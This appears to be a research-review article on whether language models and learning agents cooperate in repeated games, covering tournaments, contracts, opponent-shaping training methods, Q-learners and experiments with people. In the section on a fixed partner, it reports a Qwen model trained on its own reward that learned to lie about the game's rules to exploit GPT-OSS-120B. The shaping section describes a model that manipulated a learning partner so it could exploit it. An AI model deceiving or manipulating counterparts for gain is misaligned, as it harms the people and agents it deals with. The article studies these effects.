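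The possible scores in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma are 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and its public goods game is the three-player version described at the beginning. Two other games are less well known. In the traveller's dilemma, both players name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2. The pair does best if both name 5, but a player who expects 5 does better with 4, a player who expects 4 does better with 3, and so on down to 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10 points. If the first doesn't invest and the second doesn't share, each gets 4. If the first invests but the second doesn't share, the first gets nothing and the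 second gets 20.

The models played each game once, with no further rules, and also in a repeated version with a 0.8 probability of continuing after each round. They gave a probability for each possible move, and the program used these to draw the actual move. The researchers ran each repeated match for 15 rounds and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so that the results didn't depend on some matches happening to be very short or very long. They ran every combination of entrants three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

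They then scored the entrants in three ways. The mean is an entrant's average payoff over all match-ups, which is what it would earn if every entrant were equally common. For the second measure, fitness, they started from equal shares and ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, multiplying an entrant's share at each step by a factor that grows with its payoff:

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × payoff)

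At this rate, an entrant that steadily earned 0.05 points more than another would increase its share about 150-fold (e⁵) relative to the other's. Fitness is an entrant's payoff against the final population. The third measure, the deviation rating, treats the choice of a model as a game between users. It is based on a stable recommendation of which models to pick, and gives the highest rank to the models a user could switch to with the least regret. Adding a near-copy of an entrant doesn't affect this ranking, which is useful because Gemini appears twice and a plain average counts both versions as partners.

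To combine the games, the researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the rescaled average is also the cooperation rate, because with these payoffs every cooperative move adds the same amount to the total. The next table gives the lowest δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation in each game, along with the average results:

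| Game | δ needed | Single round | Repetition | Repetition after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Public goods | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Trust game | 0.625 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All four | | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

With δ at 0.8, cooperation is an equilibrium in every game. But the models came closest to full cooperation in the trust game, where it is hardest to sustain in theory, and cooperated much less in the traveller's dilemma, where it is easiest. Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. The models' choices evidently reflected the fact that repetition makes cooperation worthwhile, but not how much more worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it appeared so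 often in their training data.

A 77 percent cooperation rate may seem high after the previous section, where a sentence about maximising one's points made three of five models defect almost everywhere. GPT-4o was one of those three, but here it had the same goal and earned 1.75 points a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, close to the average of 1.77. Unlike the earlier prompt, this one stated the chance of another round, mentioned that a move "may influence" what the others do later, and let GPT-4o reason before answering. Any of these differences could have kept it from treating each round as a separate game.

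### Which models earned the most under repetition?

| Entrant | Mean | Fitness after selection | Deviation rating (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.97 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.64 | 4.8 |

GPT-5.2, Qwen and GPT-4o often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, despite having information that more rounds would probably follow. They also had the three lowest means. In the traveller's dilemma, they earned between 2.4 and 3.0 points a round, while Claude and the two Gemini entrants earned between 3.3 and 3.5. So here the models that opened cooperatively earned the most against one another.

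In the public goods game, the cooperative models' advantage became clear only after selection. In the equal mix, all six entrants earned between 1.14 and 1.20 points, and Gemini with reasoning came second to last. Against the final population, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned about 1.49 or 1.50, almost the full 1.5 from mutual cooperation, while the three early defectors earned between 1.24 and 1.31. In a group of three, one defector can disrupt cooperation between the other two players. An entrant that cooperates well therefore gains little until most of its partners do too.

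Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Beating the other player was hardly ever among them. This fits the results, since a model trying to outscore its partner would have had good reason to defect.

### Why selection works in opposite directions

Selection raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition and lowered it from 0.07 to 0.02 in the single-round games. The 0.02 comes entirely from the trust game, because in the other three games the population ended with exactly the payoff it would get if everyone defected.

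The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 makes it easy to see why. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. If a model cooperates in a share *c* of its moves and its partners cooperate in a share *q* of theirs, it earns on average

1 + 2*q* − *c*

In a single round, partners choose before they have seen anything, so *q* is the same for every model in the population. Payoffs therefore differ only because of each model's own *c*, and the model with the lowest *c* always earns the most. GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half of the time, earned 0.72 points, while the other entrants earned between 1.06 and 1.28. Selection removes such a model, but the others' extra points came from its cooperation. The population's average payoff is 1 plus its average cooperation rate, so everyone's payoff then falls towards 1.

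In a repeated game, *q* depends on the model's past behaviour. Suppose its partners answer each additional cooperative move with an average of *r* cooperative moves. The model gives up 1 point for each such move and gains 2*r* in return, so cooperating raises its score if *r* is greater than one half. In a single round, *r* is 0. Among models that mostly reciprocate, *r* is high and early defectors lose more than they gain. They are therefore removed by the same pressure that removes cooperators from the single-round game. As the defectors' share shrinks, the remaining models meet more partners who return cooperation, which raises *r* further.

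This also explains the results of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. At δ = 0.25, most matches ended after one round, before a partner could reciprocate, and Gemini took over by defecting. At δ = 0.9, most of the field reciprocated, and both models did about equally well by cooperating on most moves.

### Always defect is still an equilibrium

A population that reaches 0.99 under selection did not have to end up there. *r* is a property of the partners, and among players who always defect it is 0 however long the game lasts, so universal defection remains an equilibrium, as the first section noted.

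How many reciprocators does selection need to begin with? With these payoffs and δ at 0.8, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 points each over an average match, and two players who always defect earn 5 each. When they meet, the defector gets 7 and the tit-for-tat player 4. If tit-for-tat makes up a share *x* of the population, it earns more when

10*x* + 4(1 − *x*) > 7*x* + 5(1 − *x*)

which simplifies to *x* > 1/4. Above a quarter, tit-for-tat grows until it has taken over, and below a quarter it dies out. *CoopEval* started from equal shares of six entrants that all cooperated to some extent when the prisoner's dilemma was repeated, so its populations probably began well above such a threshold. The GPT-4o strategies of Willis and colleagues show the other side. Once two-thirds of the players were aggressive, cooperative strategies lost their advantage.

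Replicator dynamics also only changes the shares of strategies already present. It can't introduce a program that cooperates until it finds a weakness in Gemini 3 Flash if nobody has entered one. Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well cooperation would hold up against agents built or trained to exploit it.

### When partners change every round

In most markets, an agent deals with many partners and knows them by their reputation. Tewolde and colleagues studied this situation by pairing models with new partners in every round and showing them records of past play. The records covered the partner's own recent games and, in one of two versions, also the games of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. In theory, this extra information helps a player tell an unprovoked defection from the justified punishment of a defector.

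| Mechanism | Average in the equal mix | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, long record | 0.23 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation worked much less well than repetition, and the longer record made things worse. The models defected in 80 to 100 percent of cases against a partner who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. In the formula above, *r* was low, so a reputation for cooperating was worth little.

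A cooperative model then earns less than its partners. In the first round of the public goods game, the Gemini entrants mostly contributed, while the other models chose to free-ride at least half the time. The two Gemini entrants, which did best under repetition, finished last and second to last in that game with either type of record. With the long record, Gemini with reasoning averaged 0.95 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, and Qwen led with 1.15.

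The researchers computed selection from the payoffs of each combination of models. They have no figure for it here because partners change all the time, so what a model earns depends on the whole population at once. Judging by the payoffs in the public goods game, selection might well have favoured the free-riders, as it did in the single-round games.

### Mediators and contracts

Two other mechanisms work without repetition. One is a mediator, a program that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it, following a rule that all players know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If both delegate, they get 2 points each. A player who stays out while the other delegates faces a defection and gets at most 1 point, so players no longer gain anything by staying out.

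A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that a player who defects on a cooperator must pay that partner 2 points:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Player defects | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. This gives a player a stronger reason to cooperate than repetition or a mediator does, because the player no longer has to guess what the partner will do. But somebody has to enforce the payment, and a mediator requires everyone to trust it with their move.

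In *CoopEval* the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, and all of them voted. The winning mediator applied to any player who delegated to it, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. One good proposal was usually enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which is the main reason mediation did worse than contracts in the equal mix. Once selection had reduced these two models' share of the mix, the models cooperated fully under both mechanisms.

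Contracts move points between players, so a model can earn more than it would from full cooperation, at another's expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too accommodating. Under contracts in the public goods game, it averaged 0.85 points, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78 and Gemini without reasoning 1.64, both more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The averages for Claude and Qwen varied widely over the three repetitions, so their exact values are unreliable.

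Qwen's lead did not last under selection. In one plotted run, it started with the second-highest payoff of the six and finished with the second-lowest. Qwen's average against the final populations fell to 1.47, just below the 1.50 that those populations earned as a whole, while Claude's rose to 1.15.

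## What happens when models are trained on their own reward?

Training changes how a model plays, whereas selection among fixed models changes only how common each one is. Two agents that each learn only from their own payoff often end up defecting against each other, even where cooperation would earn them more.

### Why two learners drift toward defection

Suppose two programs, A and B, play a long prisoner's dilemma with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs. After B cooperates, A cooperates with probability *x*, and after B defects, A always defects. B ignores what A does and cooperates with probability *q*. Their average payoffs per round are

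A: 1 + 4*q* − *xq* − *xq*²

B: 1 + 4*xq* − *q* − *xq*²

Let *x* and *q* both start at 0.5. B then earns more if it cooperates more often, because A returns some of its cooperation. But A earns more if it lowers *x*, because B's moves don't depend on A's and A loses points each time it cooperates. A's training therefore reduces *x*, and once *x* falls to about a third, B no longer gains by cooperating and begins to defect as well. Both end up with 1 point a round, although they would have earned 3 each with *x* and *q* at 1.

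A's reciprocity was valuable only because it taught B to cooperate. A's updates don't include this benefit because they are based on what A would earn against B as it is now.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, credit Sandholm and Crites with showing in 1996 that simple reinforcement learners tend to end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Jakob Foerster and colleagues found the same for policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's parameters in the direction that raises its expected payoff, and proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA for short. A LOLA agent evaluates its strategy against the partner as the partner will be after its next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and its partner, V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, and η the partner's learning rate. Written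 with payoffs instead of losses, the objective in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) is then to maximise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). In the example, A's own payoff falls by 0.75 for each unit that *x* rises, which is why ordinary training lowers *x*. LOLA adds 9η to this slope, because a unit of *x* increases B's next step toward cooperation by 3η, and a unit of *q* is worth 3 points to A. If η is above 1/12, A therefore becomes more reciprocal instead of less.

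Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in a setting where two ordinary learners defected. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against other learning methods, so in this case the agent that maximised its own reward was also cooperative. But the method assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

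### Three games for language models

Unlike small networks trained from scratch, language models have already learned from human writing, and they often cooperate before anyone trains them on a game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this earlier learning keeps them cooperative when they are trained on their own reward.

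They used three games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, and they called its moves A and B to make it harder to recognise.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in every round. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points per item. Both can see all the values, and the two players' values differ for at least one kind. Each player then claims a number of each kind, and if the two claims exceed the supply, the players share the items in proportion to their claims. Cooperating means leaving each kind to whoever values it more and evenly splitting any kind both value equally, while a greedy player claims everything.

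Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide, but it adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Neither knows the other's hand, so each sends a message before claiming coins. They can lie, but both players see the hands and claims before the next round begins.

If each player gets the winning hand half the time, the rules give these average payoffs per round:

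| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Cooperator against greedy player | Greedy player against cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 25 | 52.5 |

In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player that claims coins worth only 1 point each to it gains an average of just 2.5 points a round, while its partner loses 25. By the grim trigger calculation from the first section, cooperation in both splitting games is an equilibrium at a lower δ than the 0.5 needed in the prisoner's dilemma. In training, points in each round counted for 0.9 or 0.96 times as much as those in the round before, so a learner that could foresee its partner's reaction had good reason to cooperate.

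### Every model became greedy

Piche and colleagues trained small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having each model play itself. They ran games in groups that began with the same random draws, so that differences in score came only from the players' choices. For every move, the program compared the points the agent earned from then on with the average in the other games of the group. This difference is the move's advantage, and training made moves with a positive advantage more likely. The researchers call the method multi-agent GRPO, after GRPO, a common way of training language models on tasks they do alone.

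All the models ended up earning roughly what greedy players earn in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started above 1 point a round and gradually fell to 1. In the splitting games, the Qwen models earned more than greedy players for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started out playing badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, models claimed everything, including items that were worth more to the partner. In Trust-and-Split, they sent each other honest messages about which hand they held and then both claimed all the coins.

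Playing against a copy of itself did not help a model cooperate, because the program rewarded each copy's moves only with the points that copy earned. The fixed number of rounds does not seem to be the cause of defection either, even though backward induction gives rational players a reason to defect throughout such a game. Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they trained with games of random length, and another training method produced almost full cooperation in the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

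### When the partner really is fixed

Treating the partner as fixed is a mistake only if the partner is learning too. Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on its own reward in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and did not train it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it misstated the rules, for example by claiming that its scissors beat the partner's rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins. In the exchange the researchers reproduce, its reasoning worked through the arithmetic without considering that the claim might be a lie.

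The same training also taught a model to exploit GPT-5 nano, though the researchers ran this experiment only once. In both cases the training worked as intended, since exploiting a partner that doesn't retaliate earns the most reward.

### Rewarding the sum of both payoffs

One possible remedy is to reward each agent for the total that both players earn. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way in Trust-and-Split. These agents earned 49.9 points each when they played one another, almost the full 50. Against greedy agents trained on their own reward, they earned 17.5 points while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

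The 17.5 points are even fewer than the 25 that a cooperator would get by claiming all ten coins whenever it held the winning hand. The cooperators must therefore have claimed fewer than ten coins in some of those rounds, which they are very unlikely to have done when playing one another. The greedy agents' messages or earlier claims probably led them to ask for less.

An agent that maximises the two players' combined points values 10 points for a greedy partner as much as 10 points for itself. It has a reason to punish greed only if punishment makes the partner behave better later. Its partner in training had the same goal, so the agent had little opportunity to learn that punishment can have this effect.

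### How Advantage Alignment works

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes the method impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. Advantage Alignment assumes that a partner tends to choose moves that bring it high payoffs, so an agent can encourage helpful moves by making sure the partner does well after them.

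In own-reward training, the credit for a move in round *t* is the agent's own advantage, A₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit = A₁(*t*) + βγ × A₂(*t*) × [γA₁(*t* − 1) + γ²A₁(*t* − 2) + …]

A₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage, which is positive if the partner earned more than usual from round *t* on. The bracket adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds to measure how well the match has been going for the agent. The discount factor γ sets how quickly rounds lose weight as they get older, and β sets the strength of the whole term. When β is 0, the formula reduces to own-reward training.

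The sign of the second term depends on both the partner's advantage and the bracket:

| | Move helps the partner | Move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Match has gone well for the agent | Move becomes more likely | Move becomes less likely |
| Match has gone badly for the agent | Move becomes less likely | Move becomes more likely |

For example, suppose that a cooperative move has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and 0.8 for the partner, and that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. If the agent's advantage was 0.4 in each of the three previous rounds, the bracket is 0.98 and the credit is −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15, so the agent learns to cooperate in that situation. If its advantage was −0.4 in each of those rounds, the credit is −0.2 − 0.35 = −0.55, so it learns to defect.

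Duque and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages. They also proved that their extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is one, so the term can steer two learners toward reciprocity but has no effect once they have settled on defecting.

If β, which sets the strength of the term, is too large, an agent can raise its credit by doing badly itself, because two negative numbers in the second term multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play in each game. Training also requires the partner's payoffs, which a company may not know if the partner belongs to another company. The trained agent doesn't need them to play.

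*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding a term for each partner. Since the bracketed part is the same in every term, the formula doesn't distinguish the partner who caused the agent's losses from the others.

### What the trained agents did

With Advantage Alignment, Qwen-2.5-7B learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents earned about 2.96 of 3 points with their copies and lost only the first round to a player who always defected. In the other two games, the average results over eight training runs were:

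| Partner | Split No-Comm, agent / partner | Trust-and-Split, agent / partner |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

Piche and colleagues then froze these agents and trained new ones against them in Trust-and-Split, using only the new agents' own reward. The same training had earlier led an agent to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, but the new agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most from a partner that returned both cooperation and greed. Own-reward training can therefore produce cooperation if the partner already reciprocates and doesn't change.

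In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended with the model playing greedily. Piche and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate moves and those used in training, which also made the models drift from the required format. If the models in these two runs earned the greedy payoff when playing their copies, the other six runs averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, fairly close to the maximum in both.

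The failed runs probably also explain much of the apparent exploitation of unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, a fully greedy agent earns 141.7 points from such a partner and leaves it 68.3. Removing two runs with those scores changes the averages from 134 for the agent and 102.7 for the partner to about 131 and 114. The remaining agents still took more than their share, as the own-reward part of the formula would encourage with a partner that never retaliates. In Trust-and-Split, the same calculation gives the two sides about equal scores.

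The extra term was necessary, since agents trained with β at 0 became greedy in every game, but it wasn't sufficient. During training, the agents played half their games against older versions of themselves, and without these partners their payoff in Split No-Comm fell to 82.7, the greedy level. The method also failed to transfer to Olmo 3 7B with the settings that had worked for Qwen in Trust-and-Split. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed output. Tuning the settings for Olmo might have helped, but the researchers did not try this.

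Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat takes less compute than training it. This worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, where the instruction is easy to follow, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

### Shaping a partner in order to exploit it

An agent that accounts for its partner's learning won't necessarily use this to cooperate. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of Gemma 2 2B models in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. When each model was trained on its own reward, both always ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round.

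The researchers then used a method called ShapeLLM to turn one of the two models into a "shaper". The partner still updated after every game, but the shaper updated only after every five games, based on its total from all five. If the shaper gave up points in one game and this changed what the partner did in the next, the later gains counted toward the shaper's reward. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, but this information alone was not enough to produce the effect.

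After training, the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back to a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally cut back further. The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so training it on its own reward had failed to maximise that reward, probably because it hardly ever tried defecting any more. Shapers did just as well against partners that initially cooperated about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time.

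Like a LOLA agent, the shaper was maximising its own reward. The outcomes seem to differ mainly because of the partner. Two LOLA agents can each influence what the other learns, while the shaper faced an ordinary learner that could not shape it in return. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* describes LOLA as a way to exploit such learners.

The outcome also depends on the shaper's goal. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's highest payoff, the pair cooperated and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 points a round. When they rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs, it ended up cooperating with a partner that defected. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum had the same weakness.

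Researchers can also build moral goals into the reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues cite Tennant and colleagues (2025), who use games to train language models toward moral alignment. Whether a moral reward leaves an agent open to exploitation depends on what it penalises or rewards. With the 5/3/1/0 payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points more than cooperating. A penalty of more than 2 points for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round would outweigh that gain as long as the partner kept cooperating, and the agent could still defect against a defector without penalty. A reward equal to the sum of both players' payoffs does not depend on whether the partner cooperated in the previous round.

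Training can also reward particular moves directly. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) describe rewarding Gemma 3 12B for making the move that a chosen game-theoretic solution prescribes. Whether the model learns to cooperate therefore depends largely on which solution is chosen.

### Learning programs that do reach cooperation

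Some much simpler programs learn to cooperate from their own reward alone. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for each move in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the situations are usually the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The program mostly picks the move with the higher value, sometimes tries a random one, and updates its estimate after each round:

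new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (points in this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained pairs of such programs with T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and three values of R. They compared the trained programs with people who had played the same games against each other in laboratories. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, for the programs first and then for people:

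| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| δ = 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| δ = 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| δ = 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

Both groups generally cooperated more when the reward for cooperating was higher and the game was more likely to continue, but the programs needed much stronger incentives. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in every cell except the one with the lowest δ and R, yet the programs hardly ever cooperated in several of the others.

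When the programs cooperated, they often played differently from people, who mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. At R = 48 and δ of 0.9 or more, the programs' most common strategy was to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two programs using this strategy against each other alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A defector could easily exploit the strategy.

When the programs explored at random far more during training, win-stay-lose-shift became their most common strategy in the games with high R and δ. At δ = 0.95 and R of 40 or 48, they cooperated slightly more than people did. But at R = 32 and the same δ, 92 percent of them always defected.

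Q-learners can cooperate even when they cannot remember the previous round and so cannot retaliate. Banchio and Mantegazza studied such programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). When both programs defect, their estimates of the reward from defecting fall quickly, and they return to cooperation for a while. The programs cooperated in such cycles when the reward for joint cooperation was high enough and defected when it was low.

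Most of these experiments reduce exploration over time, and some economists suspect that the cooperation is a side effect of this. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, kept exploration constant, so their programs never settled on a strategy permanently. For some payoffs and settings, the programs still spent most of their time playing cooperative strategies. A run of chance results is less likely to reverse a program's choice when the preferred move looks much better than the alternative. Which strategies dominated depended on the size of this gap when both programs played win-stay, lose-shift, compared with its size when both always defected.

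Payoffs explain part of the contrast with language models. One measure of the temptation to defect is (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.72, 0.4 and 0.08 for R = 32, 40 and 48, and 0.5 for the 5/3/1/0 payoffs. Q-learners would therefore probably cooperate only in a minority of rounds at δ = 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used. But the ratio is only 0.24 in Split No-Comm and 0.1 in Trust-and-Split. Q-learners often cooperate at ratios that low, while the language models still became greedy.

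The length of the relationship may explain more. In the main experiment by Kasberger and colleagues, two Q-learners trained together in a single unbroken game of up to a billion rounds, which gives cooperation time to develop. The language models trained on separate ten-round games. When Kasberger and colleagues put Q-learners in groups of ten and changed their partners after each game, cooperation stayed below 10 percent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Splitting a game into shorter ones with the same partner made little difference, so the change of partner seems to matter more than the interruption. The language models always played copies of themselves, and it is unclear why having a constant partner did not help them as it helped the Q-learners.

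## Does cooperating pay when the partner is a person?

A person may give up money to punish unfair treatment, or treat a machine worse than they would treat another person. Either habit could change what an agent earns by cooperating. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at two British universities between March and June 2026. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points and mutual defection 17, while a player who defected alone got 37 and the partner got nothing. Each person played seven games with δ at 0.8.

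Three groups played against GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. The first group could not communicate with it, the second chatted with it once before each game, and the third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted before every round with another participant instead. The next table gives people's cooperation rates and the estimated share of people using each strategy, in percent:

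| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 49 | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Punish for two rounds, then forgive | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment between people, by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), chatting before every round raised cooperation by another 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the later chats to repair cooperation after a defection, and that there was little to repair with GPT-5.2. In every group, the model cooperated in the first round of at least about nine in ten games, and its play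 most resembled tit-for-tat. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 82 percent of cases after a single chat, 95 percent with chat every round and 99.6 percent without chat.

People who always defected earned less than they could have. Against a tit-for-tat partner, constant defection earns 105 points in an average game (37 + 4 × 17) and constant cooperation earns 150, or £8.40 and £12 at the experiment's exchange rate. Cooperating can pay even if the partner will probably defect. If the partner plays either grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is the better reply when the chance of a grim trigger partner exceeds 27 percent. Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 percent of games. People seem to have learned only slowly that cooperating paid, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games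 to 52 percent in the last three.

With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. In the last three games the difference shrank to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The two groups also played in different cities, and the chats lasted up to 120 seconds with the AI but up to 40 with a person.

The difference in strategies is harder to interpret. Tit-for-tat was clearly more common with a human partner (p = 0.001), but the evidence that unconditional cooperation was more common with the AI is weaker (p = 0.062). Anwar and Georgalos caution that only rounds after a defection help tell most of these strategies apart. Such rounds made up 16 percent of play with the chatting AI and 29 percent with a human partner, so some of the apparent unconditional cooperators may never have had a defection to retaliate against.

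### Would the model have earned more by defecting?

The estimated strategies allow a rough calculation of what an agent would earn from these people. It ignores the 9 to 17 percent of moves in which they deviated from their strategies. In points per average game, the results are:

| Agent's strategy | No chat | One chat | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 117 | 148 | 145 |
| Always defect | 103 | 121 | 148 |

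Tit-for-tat earns more in the first two groups, even though 40 percent of the people in the first always defect. In the third, always defect earns slightly more because it earns 185 points against each unconditional cooperator. But the "unconditional cooperator" label has the least evidence behind it. If those people would have responded to a defection as grim trigger players do, always defect would earn only 116 points.

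Cooperating therefore earned GPT-5.2 high payoffs with people who could talk to it. It is unclear whether exploiting them would have earned more, because GPT-5.2 so rarely defected first. A person might also react more strongly to a defection that followed a promise.

### Promises and threats

GPT-5.2 explained its plans at length in the chats before a game. 98 percent of its contributions contained a rule for the whole game, and 96 percent a threat to punish defection. Only 21 percent of people's contributions contained such a rule. When two people chatted, they typically wrote two words and never threatened to punish, yet tit-for-tat was their most common strategy.

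Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. These figures combine messages from people and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 made most of the threats, including about 544 of the 558 made with chat before every round. In 108 of those 558 cases, the partner had just defected, so the researchers could check whether punishment followed, and it did in half of them. People made at most about 14 of these threats, so GPT-5.2 must have carried out between 43 and 57 percent of its own threats in those cases. Some may have been warnings about a further defection, in which case GPT-5.2 could have cooperated once more without breaking its word.

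The model was much less forgiving without chat. It punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six cases out of ten it kept defecting until the game ended. Akata and colleagues found similarly unforgiving play in GPT-4. With chat before every round, punishments lasted 0.85 rounds on average.

Game theorists call messages like these cheap talk, because sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs and nobody enforces them. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, gave a learning program a set of pre-programmed messages. According to Anwar and Georgalos, this roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it to about the level found between two people.

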